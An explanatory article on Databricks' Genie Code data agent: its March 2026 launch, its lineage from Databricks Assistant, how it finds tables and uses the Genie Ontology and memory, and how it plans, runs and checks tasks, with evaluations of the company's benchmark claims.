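# Genie Code, the Databricks agent for data work

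## What Databricks launched in March 2026

Genie Code is an AI agent for data work that the American software company Databricks launched on March 11, 2026. It runs inside the Databricks platform, where it writes and executes code to build data pipelines, train machine learning models, make dashboards and track down faults. It is intended for developers and other technical staff, according to Databricks' documentation page *Genie Code*. In practice, that means data engineers, data scientists and analysts. Most of the public evidence about the product comes from Databricks.

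Databricks sells a cloud platform where organizations store and process data and use it to build AI systems. Its founders created Apache Spark, a widely used program for processing large amounts of data, according to *Databricks Assistant*, a page on DA-bench, a site that tests data assistants. Databricks (2026) said in its launch press release that it had more than 20,000 customer organizations, including Adidas, Mastercard, Unilever and over 60% of the Fortune 500.

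A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A chain of bakeries wants a report every morning on what each shop sold the day before. The tills send their receipts to a table, a grid with one row per sale and columns for the time, shop, product and price. An analyst opens the table in a notebook, a document made of a column of cells that hold code, its results and written comments. She finds that some receipts arrived twice and that refunds appear as negative sales, so she tries out code to handle both.

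An engineer then turns her code into a data pipeline, a program that runs every night, collects new receipts, removes duplicates, separates refunds and writes each shop's totals to a second table. A dashboard, a page of charts, reads that table and shows the totals to the managers. Once the managers use the dashboard to order flour, it and the pipeline are a production system, meaning other people depend on them and a fault costs money. Engineers therefore normally test changes in a separate "staging" environment first.

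Unity Catalog is the Databricks register of all these things. For each table, it stores a description, the permissions to read or change it, and its lineage, which is the record of where the data came from and where it goes next. In the bakery, the lineage of a chart leads back to the totals table, then to the nightly pipeline, and then to the receipts.

If the supplier of the tills renames the column "price" to "gross_price", the pipeline may stop with an error or carry on and write zeros, even though nobody at the bakery has changed the code. In *Introducing Genie ZeroOps*, a Databricks blog post, Aslam, Kats and colleagues list late-arriving data and changes like this one among the usual reasons why pipelines break. They warn that a silent error can sit in a production table for weeks. Someone who can follow the lineage back from the wrong chart has a good chance of finding the renamed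 column, which is hard to find from the pipeline's code alone.

### Autocomplete, chat and agents

Autocomplete predicts the rest of the line an engineer is typing, and she accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. A chat assistant takes a request in ordinary language and replies with an explanation or a block of code, but the engineer still has to run the code and bring any error message back to the chat. Databricks' *June 2024* (2024) release notes describe this older kind of help, in which the company's assistant analysed an error in a notebook and suggested a fix for the user to act on.

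In an agent, a language model chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool (a "tool call"), reads the result and chooses the next action, until the task is done or a person stops it. If an engineer asks why yesterday's totals are all zero, an agent can query the totals table, look up its lineage, find the renamed column, edit the pipeline's code, run it and check the new totals. Microsoft, which offers Databricks on its Azure cloud, documented some of Genie Code's tools, which can search for tables, edit a notebook, run its cells and read their output.

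Databricks' *Genie Code features and capabilities* lists three older forms of help alongside the agent: autocomplete, error diagnosis and a "Quick Fix" function. The same language model could support all of them, but they differ in how much the surrounding software lets the model do before a person has to act. In March 2026, users switched between a Chat mode and an Agent mode; the agent has since become the default.

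### The announcement

Databricks claimed five abilities for Genie Code in its press release:

- It does the work of a machine learning engineer from start to finish. It plans, writes and deploys models, logs the experiments in MLflow (software that keeps a record of such trials) and tunes the serving endpoints, the services through which other programs request a model's predictions.
- It builds pipelines the way a senior engineer would. It allows for differences between staging and production, sets up change data capture, which means picking up the changes in a source as they occur, and applies quality rules such as "no sale without a shop number".
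- It watches pipelines and AI models in the background, sorts and investigates failures, and adjusts computing resources before a person steps in.
- It knows the company it works for. Through Unity Catalog it follows the existing access rules, interprets business terms and reaches data in outside systems.
- It gets better with use, because a persistent memory updates its instructions from past interactions and coding preferences.

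In the release, Databricks also reported that Genie Code succeeded on 77.1% of data science tasks in a test, compared with 32.1% for a leading coding agent. It also announced that it had bought Quotient AI, a startup that evaluates agents.

Ali Ghodsi, the co-founder and chief executive of Databricks, said that software development had moved in six months from AI that assists with code to agents that do the engineering. He argued that data teams would follow, into a world "where AI agents do the work, guided by humans". Databricks called this "Agentic Data Work" and contrasted it with existing tools, which it said help write code but leave planning, checking and maintenance to the data team.

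In March, Genie Code worked under close supervision from its user. Microsoft's documentation from two days after the launch describes an agent that could ask its user to clarify a plan, requested approval before running code, and needed the user to stay on the browser tab where it was working. Three months later, *What's new in Genie Code at Data + AI Summit 2026* (Powell, Oshri and Hutchins, 2026), another Databricks post, called the product up to then "primarily interactive". So "autonomous" in the press release fits the steps the agent took within a supervised session, but not work done while the user was elsewhere. The background monitoring in the list above was not yet available.

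heise online's *Databricks presents Genie Code*, which summarizes the company's launch post, reports that Genie Code was generally available immediately, as a finished product and no longer a trial. It also reports that users could find the agent in notebooks, in the SQL editor (SQL is the standard language for querying tables) and in the editor for Lakeflow, Databricks' products for building and scheduling pipelines. The article adds that the agent needed no elaborate configuration.

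On Azure, Microsoft still told customers to enable both a preview of Agent mode and a setting for AI features that run on partners' models. Databricks' own release notes conflict on when dashboard authoring became generally available. Its *March 2026* (2026) notes give March 11 as the general availability date for data science, data engineering and dashboard authoring. Its *AI/BI and Genie One release notes 2026* (2026) list dashboard authoring in public preview, a trial stage open to customers, on March 12, then announce its general availability on May 28 and again on July 23. The second set of notes covers dashboards specifically, so dashboard authoring was probably still in preview at launch.

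### The earlier Databricks Assistant

In its release notes, under the heading "Databricks Assistant is now Genie Code", Databricks announced a new name for a product that already had users, along with expanded abilities for multi-step tasks. Its press release of the same day presented Genie Code as "a new addition to Genie" and did not mention a predecessor.

Databricks Assistant began in 2023 as a helper that wrote SQL and Python code and resolved errors. It became an agent on September 3, 2025, when its Agent mode entered beta, according to Databricks' *September 2025* (2025) release notes. Wendell, Oshri and colleagues, in *Introducing Databricks Assistant Data Science Agent*, wrote that from a single prompt this version could explore a table, write and run code, correct errors over several attempts and train forecasting models, using MLflow where needed. It could also search Unity Catalog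 for suitable tables and draft a plan before longer jobs. It asked for approval before running code, which users could give for one run, the whole conversation or everything. Microsoft's description of Genie Code in March 2026 closely matches this one on each point.

Databricks expanded the agent quickly in the months before the March launch. According to its *December 2025* (2025) release notes, Agent mode entered public preview on December 23 and was on by default for most customers. On February 4, 2026, according to the *February 2026* (2026) release notes, the agent gained connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to other software and data. A day later, Microsoft (2026) listed a beta for dashboards, still under the name "Assistant for dashboard authoring".

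The March launch mainly extended an existing agent. The agent left preview for data science and began to cover data engineering, which Wendell and colleagues had described in September as something Databricks was "building towards". They had also planned a more modest version of the self-updating memory, with instructions that would be easier to update.

Outside accounts leave it unclear how much Genie Code improved on Databricks Assistant. Hubert-Dudek, a member of Databricks' MVP programme for outside experts, wrote in *Databricks Assistant is now Genie Code* that the biggest difference was the agent's awareness of a user's data and file structure. At least the awareness of data predated the launch. In November 2025, the consultancy Thoughtworks wrote in *Databricks Assistant* that the Assistant had a native understanding of data context, including the descriptions in Unity Catalog. Hubert-Dudek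 may have noticed that this understanding had improved, or may have been referring mainly to the awareness of files.

Release notes from Databricks (2026) show that in June 2026 the table that logs Genie Code use still carried the old name, as `system.access.assistant_events`. Because Genie Code is a continuation of the Assistant, tests of the Assistant's Agent mode from late 2025 are evidence about an early version of Genie Code.

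### The other Genie products

Genie is a family of AI products, which Databricks' *Genie* documentation sorts by user and task. Genie One is a simplified interface where business users ask questions about company data in ordinary language and view dashboards. Each Genie Agent is an environment for one subject area, which a data team sets up with trusted tables, metrics and business rules so that Genie One's answers are correct. Genie Code is the agent for the technical staff who build and repair the underlying systems. Genie ZeroOps, announced in June 2026, monitors production systems in the background, looks for the cause of failures and proposes fixes for a person to approve.

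At the bakery, a manager would ask Genie One which shop sold the most rye bread. The answer might draw on a Genie Agent in which the analyst has defined "sales" as sales after refunds. The engineer would build the nightly pipeline with Genie Code, and Genie ZeroOps would detect overnight that a column had been renamed.

Older documents can be misleading because the product names have changed several times. Databricks renamed its business interface from Databricks One to Genie on April 27, 2026, and from Genie to Genie One on June 9. Genie Spaces became Genie Agents on July 9. In a text from May 2026, "Genie" alone may therefore mean the business interface, the product family or the question-answering spaces. Databricks has also put the new names into its old release notes, so "Genie One" now appears to have become generally available in January 2026, months before the name existed. Microsoft's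 copy of the notes from that time uses "Databricks One".

### Why data work gets its own agent

General coding agents can also write SQL and Python, but Databricks built a separate product for data work. Ken Wong, senior director of product management at Databricks, explained why in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Databricks launches data engineering copilot and acquires agent evaluation startup Quotient AI* (2026). He said coding agents concentrate on completing code, while in data work code is largely a means to an end. He also said that "data context is not captured in source files," so the information an agent most needs is often elsewhere.

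Wong's example was annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of a company's subscriptions. To calculate it, a company has to decide whether to count a customer on a free trial or a contract that starts next month. Wong thought an agent was more likely to find the company's rule in historical query patterns, meaning the queries staff have run in the past, than in the source files. Genie Code retrieves this material and passes it to the language model, so the model can translate the request into the tables and calculations the company uses. Without it, the model can write a query that runs without errors but calculates revenue incorrectly.

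Databricks (2026) made the same case more broadly in June, when it announced the new version of Genie One. The company argued that AI changed software engineering first because source code contains all the context engineers need, whereas business knowledge is scattered across systems and partly in people's heads. Ghodsi's comparison with programming therefore holds for data teams only if someone gives the agent the context that developers get from their files.

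The argument is convincing that an agent needs lineage and past queries, as the bakery's renamed column illustrates. It is less convincing that the agent has to come from Databricks, because users can connect a general coding agent to both. Since May 28, 2026, Databricks itself has offered a beta MCP server that lets any agent ask questions about data in Unity Catalog.

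## How Genie Code finds and interprets a company's data

Genie Code has to find the right table before it can write a useful query, and in a large company, finding the table can be harder than writing the query. Data agents work among hundreds of thousands of tables, notebooks, dashboards and documents, according to *Pushing the Frontier for Data Agents with Genie*, a Databricks research post on the technology behind the Genie products. Large customers can have millions. Many of these sources are out of date or contradict each other, so the agent also has to work out which to trust.

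A wrong choice is hard to notice because someone who asks "what did we earn in May?" has no known answer to check the result against, whereas a programmer can write a test that fails when the code is wrong. Databricks adds that some questions can't be answered from the available data, and that the agent should tell the user when this happens.

In one example from the post, a Databricks employee saw that two dashboards showed spikes in the same product's revenue on different dates, and asked the agent why. No single table or document held the answer. The agent searched tables, internal documents and dashboards in parallel, compared the figures and looked up contract rates in the pricing details. When its calculations contradicted an early assumption, it corrected the assumption and checked the result.

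### From a vague request to a table

Suppose the bakery chain has grown and now has thousands of tables. An analyst asks Genie Code, "How did takings in Leeds compare with last May?" The figures are in the `rev_amt` column of the `fct_rev_daily` table. *Operationalizing Genie Ontology in Your Data Stack*, a Databricks guide by Alase and Tomlinson, uses these two names as examples of labels whose meaning an agent has to guess. Databricks describes the parts of the search in several places, and they fit together roughly as follows.

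Genie Code starts from what the user is working on. According to Databricks' *Tips to improve Genie Code responses*, that includes the code in the current notebook cell or SQL tab, their earlier questions, and their favourite and active tables. If they already have the table `fct_rev_daily` open, Genie Code may not need to search for it. They can also type @ and the table's name, which keeps the table in the agent's context for the rest of the chat.

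Otherwise Genie Code has to search. It uses semantic search, which compares meanings. A keyword search for "takings" would miss the table, because the word appears in neither name. A language model turns the description of each of the company's tables into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does this in advance and stores the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, it turns the question into an embedding too and looks for the closest entries.

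If an embedding had only two numbers, "takings" might become (0.9, 0.1), the column comment "recognized revenue in USD" (0.8, 0.2), and "staff holidays" (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Takings" scores 0.99 against the revenue comment and 0.22 against "staff holidays", so the revenue column ranks first even though it shares no word with the question. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the comparison works the same way.

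Genie searches several indexes at once and combines the results with other information about each asset. In its own tests of table discovery, Databricks found that this specialized search improved results by up to 40%, so the usual gain was probably smaller. Databricks also reports overall accuracy of over 90% for Genie, compared with 32% for a leading coding agent. The 40% figure is a better guide to what search contributes, because the version of Genie in the accuracy comparison also combined several attempts at each question and used different language models for different steps.

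A search usually returns several candidates. At the bakery they might be `fct_rev_daily`, a copy that someone made for a project in 2024, and a table of sales forecasts. Several kinds of information help the agent choose between them:

- Descriptions and comments explain what a table covers and how to read its values. Databricks gives the example of a height column that stores six feet two inches as "6-2". A comment with a sample value helps the agent read it correctly.
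- Lineage shows which tables are in use. If the managers' dashboard draws on `fct_rev_daily` and nothing draws on the copy, the copy is probably not the official version.
- Popularity shows which tables colleagues rely on. Databricks includes a company's popular data assets in the information that Genie Code uses to tailor its help.
- Past queries show how colleagues handle a table, such as which other tables they join it to and whether they subtract refunds.

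According to Databricks' documentation, Genie Code can also read sample rows when the customer allows models from outside partners. A few rows might show that the copy's data ends in December 2024, which would rule it out for a question about last May.

To make the search easier, Databricks recommends using the `/findTables` command to find a table. It also suggests starting from a simple query on the right table, so that the agent can read the column names instead of guessing them.

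### An answer in five tool calls

Databricks credits Genie Code's search with much of its advantage over general coding agents. Databricks' *Why A Frontier Data Agent Outperforms General Coding Agents* compares them on 401 tasks from the company's own work. In the task it uses as an illustration, Genie Code found the right table through semantic search and metadata, wrote one SQL query and reached the correct answer in five tool calls.

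Three general coding agents failed the same task, even with recent models from leading AI companies, a connection to Databricks through MCP and 20 minutes to finish. Each went wrong while exploring the workspace and did not recover.

An agent that cannot search by meaning has to list the available tables, open the likely ones and try out queries on them. Each attempt takes time and adds text for the model to process, and if the agent chooses a plausible but wrong table, all its later steps can be wrong too. Across the whole test, Databricks found that two of the general agents failed many tasks because they ran out of time, often after starting queries that scanned very large tables without a limit.

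Databricks picked this example, so it shows how search can help but not how often it does. The average over all 401 tasks is better evidence. Genie Code made 8.3 tool calls per task, fewer than any of the other three. But that average also includes tasks such as explaining existing code, where the agent may not have needed to search at all.

### Instructions and memory

Genie Code can also keep information between sessions, partly in text files, so users don't have to repeat themselves. A user can write her preferences in one file, and an administrator can write rules for the whole workspace in another. The administrator's rules generally take priority, according to Databricks' *Customize Genie Code with custom instructions*. Developers also leave guidance for coding agents in files named AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and Genie Code reads those in the open notebook's folder and the folders above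 it.

Genie Code ignores anything in these files beyond 20,000 characters, and it does not fetch further information that an instruction mentions. If the bakery's refund rule is in a separate handbook, someone has to copy the rule into the file, because a line such as "follow the handbook" will not be enough.

Genie Code's memory is separate from the instruction files. When a user asks the agent to remember something, it saves the fact and recalls it when relevant. The memory described in the documentation is more modest than the self-updating memory that Databricks promised at launch. However, Databricks also says Genie Code has a persistent memory of "the tables and business logic users rely on", which suggests that it may save some information without being asked.

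Genie One has its own memory, which became generally available on September 29, 2026. It can suggest facts worth saving, and it keeps each user's memories private.

Databricks' researchers have tested how much memory helps, using Genie Spaces (now Genie Agents) rather than Genie Code. *Memory scaling for AI agents* describes their experimental system, MemAlign, which stores records of past conversations and uses a language model to distil them into general rules. One rule might be that users in a certain department always mean the fiscal quarter when they write "quarter". For each new question, the system retrieves the most relevant records and rules.

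The researchers first gave the system labelled examples from ten Genie Spaces and tested it on new questions. Accuracy rose from near zero to 70% as they added examples, about 5% better than an agent with instructions written by experts. The average number of reasoning steps fell from about 20 to about 5, because the agent no longer had to explore the database from scratch.

They then used raw conversation logs from one live space, without correct answers. A language model kept only the helpful conversations. Accuracy rose from 2.5% to over 50%. After only 62 log records, the system was more accurate than with the expert instructions, which scored 33%.

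The agent began without the information it needed to answer, so its rise from almost nothing is less impressive than it looks. The comparison with the expert instructions is more useful because it suggests that ordinary use can teach an agent at least as much about a company's data as a specialist writes down, with much less work. But only one live space supports the result for unlabelled logs. A space also covers a single subject, whereas Genie Code has to search a whole workspace.

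### Genie Ontology

Instructions and memory mostly hold what individual users have told the agent. Genie Ontology, which Databricks announced on June 16, 2026, stores business knowledge for the whole company, and both Genie Code and Genie One search it. Databricks' *Genie Ontology* documentation divides this knowledge into modelled knowledge, which staff write and approve, and learned knowledge, which Genie extracts automatically.

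Staff create modelled knowledge in Unity Catalog. The most exact form is a metric view, which defines a calculation once so that everyone who queries it uses the same formula. At the bakery, a metric view could define revenue as sales minus refunds. Staff can also group assets into domains, such as finance or logistics, and write Pages that explain business terms. Databricks' *Unity Catalog semantics* documentation also describes certification, which marks an asset as trusted, and deprecation, which marks one as outdated.

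Learned knowledge consists of snippets, short statements that Genie draws from metric views, dashboards, SQL queries and Genie Agents. A snippet may define a metric ("an active user is a distinct user, counted once across all platforms"). It may also give a business rule, such as that a sales lead only counts as qualified after a demonstration, or identify the best source for revenue questions. Since October 22, 2026, Genie has also extracted snippets from queries that outside tools run on Databricks, such as dbt, a program for transforming data.

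Nobody can edit a snippet directly. If a snippet is wrong, staff have to correct the dashboard or query it came from, or write a modelled definition, which takes precedence over the snippet.

#### How it decides which source to trust

Snippets may contradict each other, so each one gets an authority score. Sundell, Wong and Georis, in *Introducing Genie One, Genie Agents, and Genie Ontology*, liken the ranking method to PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. The score depends on a definition's source, its author's authority, how often people rely on it, how closely it is tied to certified and widely used assets, and how up to date it is. Atlan, which sells a competing data catalogue, reports that Wong calls the method OntoRank.

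In PageRank, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so a link from an important page can be worth more than several links from obscure ones. If dashboards and notebooks passed scores to tables in the same way, a finance dashboard with a score of 8 that used two tables would give each of them 4. Three rarely used notebooks with a score of 1 each that read only a third table would give it a total of 3, so it would rank lower than the other two even though more assets use it.

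These numbers only show how PageRank works. Sundell and colleagues give no formula for the Ontology and no weights for the five factors, so an outsider cannot predict which of two definitions will rank higher in a close case. But according to Databricks, modelled knowledge, certified assets and carefully prepared Genie Agents generally outrank learned snippets on the same topic. For example, if a popular bakery dashboard counts refunds as sales and the metric view does not, the metric view should rank higher. When Genie cannot settle a conflict, it may ask the user.

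#### What Genie Code gets from it

In Genie Code, the Ontology mainly helps with SQL. Databricks says the agent searches it for metric definitions and hints about how to join tables. In June 2026, Powell and colleagues claimed that the Ontology also learns how a team prepares data for machine learning, trains its models and compares candidates, and that Genie Code then follows the same practices. They gave no measurements to support this.

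The Ontology reached customers in stages. According to Databricks' *Notes de version AI/BI et Genie One 2026* (2026), snippets entered public preview in Genie One on July 2, and customers had to ask to join. Databricks turned the Ontology on by default on August 6 and opened the snippets to all customers on August 13. In Genie Code, the Ontology was still in public preview in November 2026.

### How much the Ontology helps

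Sundell and colleagues cite a test as evidence for the Ontology. Databricks ran it in June 2026 on 28 data-analysis questions, and Genie answered 84.5% correctly on the first attempt. The strongest general coding agent answered 52.4% correctly and took twice as long, while the weakest answered 25% correctly. Databricks did not name the other agents.

Databricks probably ran each of the 28 questions three times. A single run could not produce a score of 84.5%, since 23 correct answers would be 82.1% and 24 would be 85.7%. With three runs, 71 correct answers out of 84 make 84.5%, and 44 make 52.4%. Repeating the questions evens out some luck but does not make the set of questions any larger. A rough calculation that treats the 28 questions as a random sample puts the true gap between about 10 and 55 percentage points. Genie was very likely better on questions like these, but this test is not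 enough to establish by how much.

The larger problem is that the test compares Genie with other products, not with Genie without the Ontology. Genie also has its own search and its own way of combining models and attempts, and either could account for part of the lead. To measure the Ontology's effect, Databricks would have to ask the same 28 questions with it switched off, and Sundell and colleagues report no such run. They also refer only to "Genie", so the score may not apply to Genie Code.

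Databricks ran Genie Code without the Ontology in the 401-task comparison because not all customers had access to the Ontology yet. The company expects the Ontology to increase Genie Code's lead, which is plausible but so far only a prediction.

An earlier experiment, from Databricks' memory study, comes closer to a proper test. The researchers built a store of company knowledge in advance from table structures, dashboard queries, glossaries and internal documents. They extracted information about each asset, enriched it and indexed it so that an agent could search it by keyword or browse it. Adding the store improved accuracy by roughly 10% on two benchmarks, one on data research and one on finding facts in product managers' notes and plans.

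The gains came mostly from questions where the agent had to translate the user's words into column names, join tables or know what a column meant. For example, one user asked about "AI consumption", which the agent had to connect to specific tables and columns. This store resembles the learned part of the Ontology, so 10% is a more realistic guess at the Ontology's contribution than the 32-point gap between Genie and its strongest competitor. It is still a guess, because the agents and questions were different.

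### Where the search goes wrong

Missing descriptions are the simplest cause of errors. If nobody has documented `fct_rev_daily`, the agent has to guess from the name whether the table includes refunds. Alase and Tomlinson suggest a description such as "daily recognized revenue, net of refunds, by product", and consider good descriptions one of the easiest improvements a company can make. Databricks offers a tool, dbxmetagen, that uses a language model to draft descriptions, which a person then has to approve. The reviewer has to know the table, though, or she may simply approve whatever the model drafted.

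Rival definitions are harder, because both may be right. The bakery's finance team might count revenue when a wholesale order is delivered, while its sales team counts it when the customer places the order. Alase and Tomlinson describe a similar problem with "customer", which may mean active accounts in one department and every account that ever existed in another. If the company has certified neither definition, the ranking may favour the more widely used one. The guide therefore advises companies to start by defining metric views for the numbers that must not be wrong.

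A metric view can also list synonyms, so that a question about "sales" leads to the right measure. On August 13, 2026, Databricks fixed a bug that had kept Genie Agents from using these synonyms.

A popular table can be obsolete. DataHub's *What Is Databricks Genie One*, from another competitor, argues that learned context reflects what people do, not what they have agreed on, so its quality depends on their habits. Databricks' ranking considers freshness, which should push old material down. But a nightly job may keep filling a table after the company has abandoned the definition behind it, and that table would look both fresh and popular. Databricks advises companies to deprecate outdated assets and to use permissions to keep stale ones out of answers, but both steps require someone to know that the table is obsolete.

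Joining tables can cause errors even when the agent has found the right ones. If the same café has three customer numbers in three systems, the agent may count it three times. Alase and Tomlinson recommend declaring in Unity Catalog which columns connect which tables, so that the agent does not have to guess. But Unity Catalog does not enforce these declarations, so a wrong one can stay in place and cause errors in every query that relies on it.

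Memory can cause an agent to repeat mistakes. Databricks' researchers saw agents cite incorrect notebooks from earlier runs and then reuse the results with even more confidence. Memories can also go out of date, so an agent may keep querying a table by its old name after someone renames it. Even a correct memory helps only if the agent searches for it, which requires the agent to suspect that a relevant memory exists. The researchers think this may be the main limit on what memory can achieve. To reduce errors and outdated facts, they recommend recording where each memory came from and rechecking it from time to time.

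Much of this requires work from the customer. Sundell and colleagues promised that Genie would solve the problem of context without requiring teams to curate it by hand. Alase and Tomlinson agree that the Ontology works from the first day, but for the highest accuracy they recommend six layers of work, from cleaning up the underlying tables to regularly checking the answers. They recommend starting with one business area and one important metric. They also leave it to each company to write its own test questions for the Ontology, with the expected answer and correct source for each, and to trace every wrong answer to the table or definition that caused it.

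## How Genie Code plans, runs and corrects a task

Once Genie Code has found the right table, it works through the task in a loop. According to Databricks, it plans a solution, retrieves context, runs code, uses the output to improve the result and fixes errors. Databricks' *Use Genie Code for data science* suggests a small task for a first try, finding the top-selling product in a sample table of bakery sales. Even this task can involve every stage.

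The user opens a notebook and types her request, including @ followed by the table's name. A term in the request such as "top-selling" could mean the most items sold or the most money earned. For more complex tasks, Genie Code may first draw up a step-by-step plan and ask about such ambiguities. Databricks calls this feature Agent Plan on its product page, *The AI agent built for data teams*, and says the user can approve the plan before Genie Code carries it out.

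Genie Code then looks up the table's columns and adds a notebook cell with code that totals each product's sales. Once the user or the approval classifier allows it, the code runs on the computing resource the page is already using. If the page has none, Databricks supplies serverless computing, which starts on demand.

Suppose the price column holds text such as "£2.40", so the addition fails. Genie Code reads the error message, adds a line that removes the pound sign and converts the rest to a number, and runs the cell again. This time the cell produces a ranking, which Genie Code also reads. If the top product name is blank, it can inspect the sales without a product name and decide how to handle them. When it finds no further problems in the output, it writes a short explanation of what it did and found.

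Genie Code sometimes pauses and asks the user to choose between Continue and Reject. Choosing Reject tells it to try something else. The user can also stop it at any time. If an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and may try again with a narrower action, according to Databricks' *Navigate Genie Code*.

Before each action, the surrounding software sends the language model the relevant conversation so far, including code and results. This is one reason long chats cost more, and it means a mistake in the second step can still affect the tenth. A user who notices a mistake can edit her earlier message and have Genie Code redo the chat from there, or branch off a new chat from a point before the mistake.

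### Two dashboards that disagree

Harder questions take many turns of the loop, and several agents may share the work. Databricks divides the agent's work on one such question, the earlier one about two dashboards with revenue spikes on different dates, into four phases. The company anonymized the case, so a bakery version with invented figures may be easier to follow.

The bakery chain normally sells £2,000 of celebration cakes a day. One dashboard shows a spike to £8,000 on May 10. Another, which normally shows £6,000, shows £12,000 on May 11. A manager asks why the dates differ.

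In the first phase, parallel discovery, several sub-agents search at the same time. A sub-agent is a separate run of a language model with a narrow job, such as searching only the dashboards or only the internal documents. In the bakery example, the sub-agents find the orders table, the price list and the queries behind both dashboards.

In the second phase, investigation, the agent extracts figures with SQL, compares them and looks for the cause of the difference. In the real case, it had to work out how the company's multi-day reports were set up. At the bakery, it finds that the second dashboard adds up three days of sales and shows the total under the last day, so sales from May 9 to 11 all appear on May 11, which would explain the dates. To check, the agent recalculates the total from the orders. On May 10, a caterer bought cakes with a list price of £7,500. Adding that to three days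 of normal sales gives £13,500, which is £1,500 more than the dashboard shows.

The mismatch leads to the third phase, self-correction. The agent had assumed that the caterer paid the list price. It looks up the contract, finds a 20% discount and corrects the order's value to £6,000, which brings the total to £12,000. Genie Code likewise had to correct an early assumption.

The last phase is verification. At the bakery, the agent could check whether every three-day total on the second dashboard equals the sum of the same three days on the first. If they match for the whole month, the explanation is very probably right.

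This question was unusually easy to check because the user supplied two sets of figures that a correct explanation had to match. The agent found its mistake only because its total differed from the dashboard's.

### Why data questions have no tests

A programmer who wants a function that sorts names can first write a test that checks that the function returns Ada, Ben and Cara when given Cara, Ada and Ben. A coding agent can then revise its code until the test passes. A data question has no known answer to test against, and Databricks points out that the only specification is the question itself.

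Genie Code's automatic error correction reliably detects errors that stop the code, such as a misspelled column name or text where a number should be. But a query that counts refunds as sales runs without an error and returns a believable number, so nothing prompts the agent to check it.

The agent can still make partial checks. It can compare its total with another table, or make sure that joining two tables has not duplicated any sales. These checks can expose a wrong answer but can't prove that an answer is right. Some data tasks have a proper test. For instance, a data scientist can score a sales forecast against months kept out of the model's training data. Answers are hardest to check for open questions about what happened and why, which make up much of an analyst's work.

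### Several attempts at one question

To make up for the missing tests, Databricks uses a method it calls parallel thinking, in which the agent works through the same question several times and combines what it found. A language model may take a different route each time, and Databricks warns that the structure and detail of Genie Code's responses vary even for the same prompt. If the attempts also contain different mistakes, comparing them can reveal some of those mistakes.

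The simplest way to combine attempts is a majority vote. Suppose each of three attempts is right with probability p, independently of the others. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three could be the wrong one. If p is 70%, these come to 34.3% and 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

Five attempts would raise this to 83.7%, for about five times the cost of a single attempt. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, at least two out of three are right only 35.2% of the time.

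These figures depend on the attempts being independent, which they often aren't. If the bakery's most popular revenue table is obsolete, all three attempts may use it and agree on the same wrong answer. Suppose shared mistakes like this make every attempt wrong on 20% of questions, and on the rest each attempt is independently right 87.5% of the time. A single attempt is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of three is now right only 76.6% of the time, and more attempts can't raise that above 80%. The user may also take agreement on a wrong answer as a sign that it is correct.

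Databricks says that Genie aggregates the relevant information from its attempts and works out the final answer from that. This is more flexible than a vote. In the cake example, Genie might find the three-day totals but miss the discount in one attempt, and find the discount but miss the totals in another. An aggregator can combine these two incomplete explanations, while a vote would have to choose one. The aggregator can also favor a single attempt over two others if only that one revealed that a table was out of date. But if every attempt missed the problem, the aggregator would have to find it itself.

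Databricks tested a similar method on KARL, a separate system of agents that search for knowledge. *KARL* (2026) explains that the aggregator reads only the short answers from each attempt, which keeps its input small, but can use tools to look things up again. On one benchmark, with five attempts per question, the aggregator's answer was better than all five attempts 23.7% of the time, which voting or picking the best attempt could not achieve. This figure counts only improvements, not how often the aggregator made a good answer worse.

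In Genie, parallel thinking improved accuracy with both models that Databricks tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. Parallel thinking also made answers slower and used more tokens, the small pieces of text that model providers usually charge for. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may gain less from repeated attempts.

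### Different models for different steps

Genie can also use a different language model for each part of a task, such as planning, the various kinds of search, writing code, and judging another model's work. Databricks researchers found that models have complementary strengths and differ in speed and price. A search may involve many simple calls, which a small, cheap model can handle, while a plan may need only one call to a more capable model. Databricks reports that using several models, together with further optimization, significantly reduced the time and cost of parallel thinking.

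A judge doesn't have the right answer either. It can detect when a query leaves out half of the question or a conclusion contradicts the figures. But if the company's documents all give the same outdated definition of revenue, a judge that relies on them probably won't flag it.

Each model also needs suitable instructions, because a prompt that works well with one may work badly with another. Databricks improves its prompts with GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a method that revises prompts automatically. GEPA first runs a prompt on sample tasks and scores the results. A language model then reads the records of those runs, including what went wrong, and writes a new version of the prompt. If a search agent kept returning old copies of tables, for example, the new prompt might include an instruction to check when each table was last updated.

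GEPA keeps the prompt with the best average score, along with prompts that do best on particular tasks. It develops further versions from the latter, so it can retain a useful idea from a prompt that is mediocre overall. It does not change the model itself. Databricks used GEPA on table search and found that it could both improve accuracy and reduce cost. Table search suits the method because researchers can prepare questions for which they already know the right table.

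#### Results for Genie and for Genie Code

Databricks tested parallel thinking, multiple models and GEPA with Genie, and its research post doesn't give separate results for Genie Code. The accuracy of over 90% was also measured with Genie, on an internal set of data analysis tasks.

The test Databricks announced at launch did cover Genie Code itself. The two tests are easy to confuse because the competing agent scored about 32% in both, but the launch test used data science tasks.

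Genie Code uses several models. At launch, heise online reported that it distributes tasks across models and tools and chooses between leading commercial, open-source and custom models. It is less clear whether it attempts a question several times. It averaged 8.3 tool calls in the 401-task comparison, which is probably too few for several full attempts, unless Databricks counted the calls from only one of them.

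### Which companies supply the models

The agent in Genie Code currently runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Databricks' *Partner-powered AI features*. The OpenAI models run on Microsoft Azure or Databricks, and the Anthropic models run on Databricks endpoints. Genie Code's simpler features use only OpenAI models, except autocomplete, which uses a Databricks-hosted model. Genie's researchers also mention Google's Gemini as a model they can try, but Google is not a current supplier.

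A customer that turns off partner models loses the agent, but Genie Code can still answer questions and suggest code using open models that Databricks selects and hosts, such as OpenAI's GPT OSS. According to Databricks, when a user runs a cell and gets an error, Quick Fix sends the error and some metadata to the hosted model, which returns a suggested edit. The model does not run the corrected code or read the result, so the user has to do both. Turning off partner models also disables chat in Genie One and Genie Agents.

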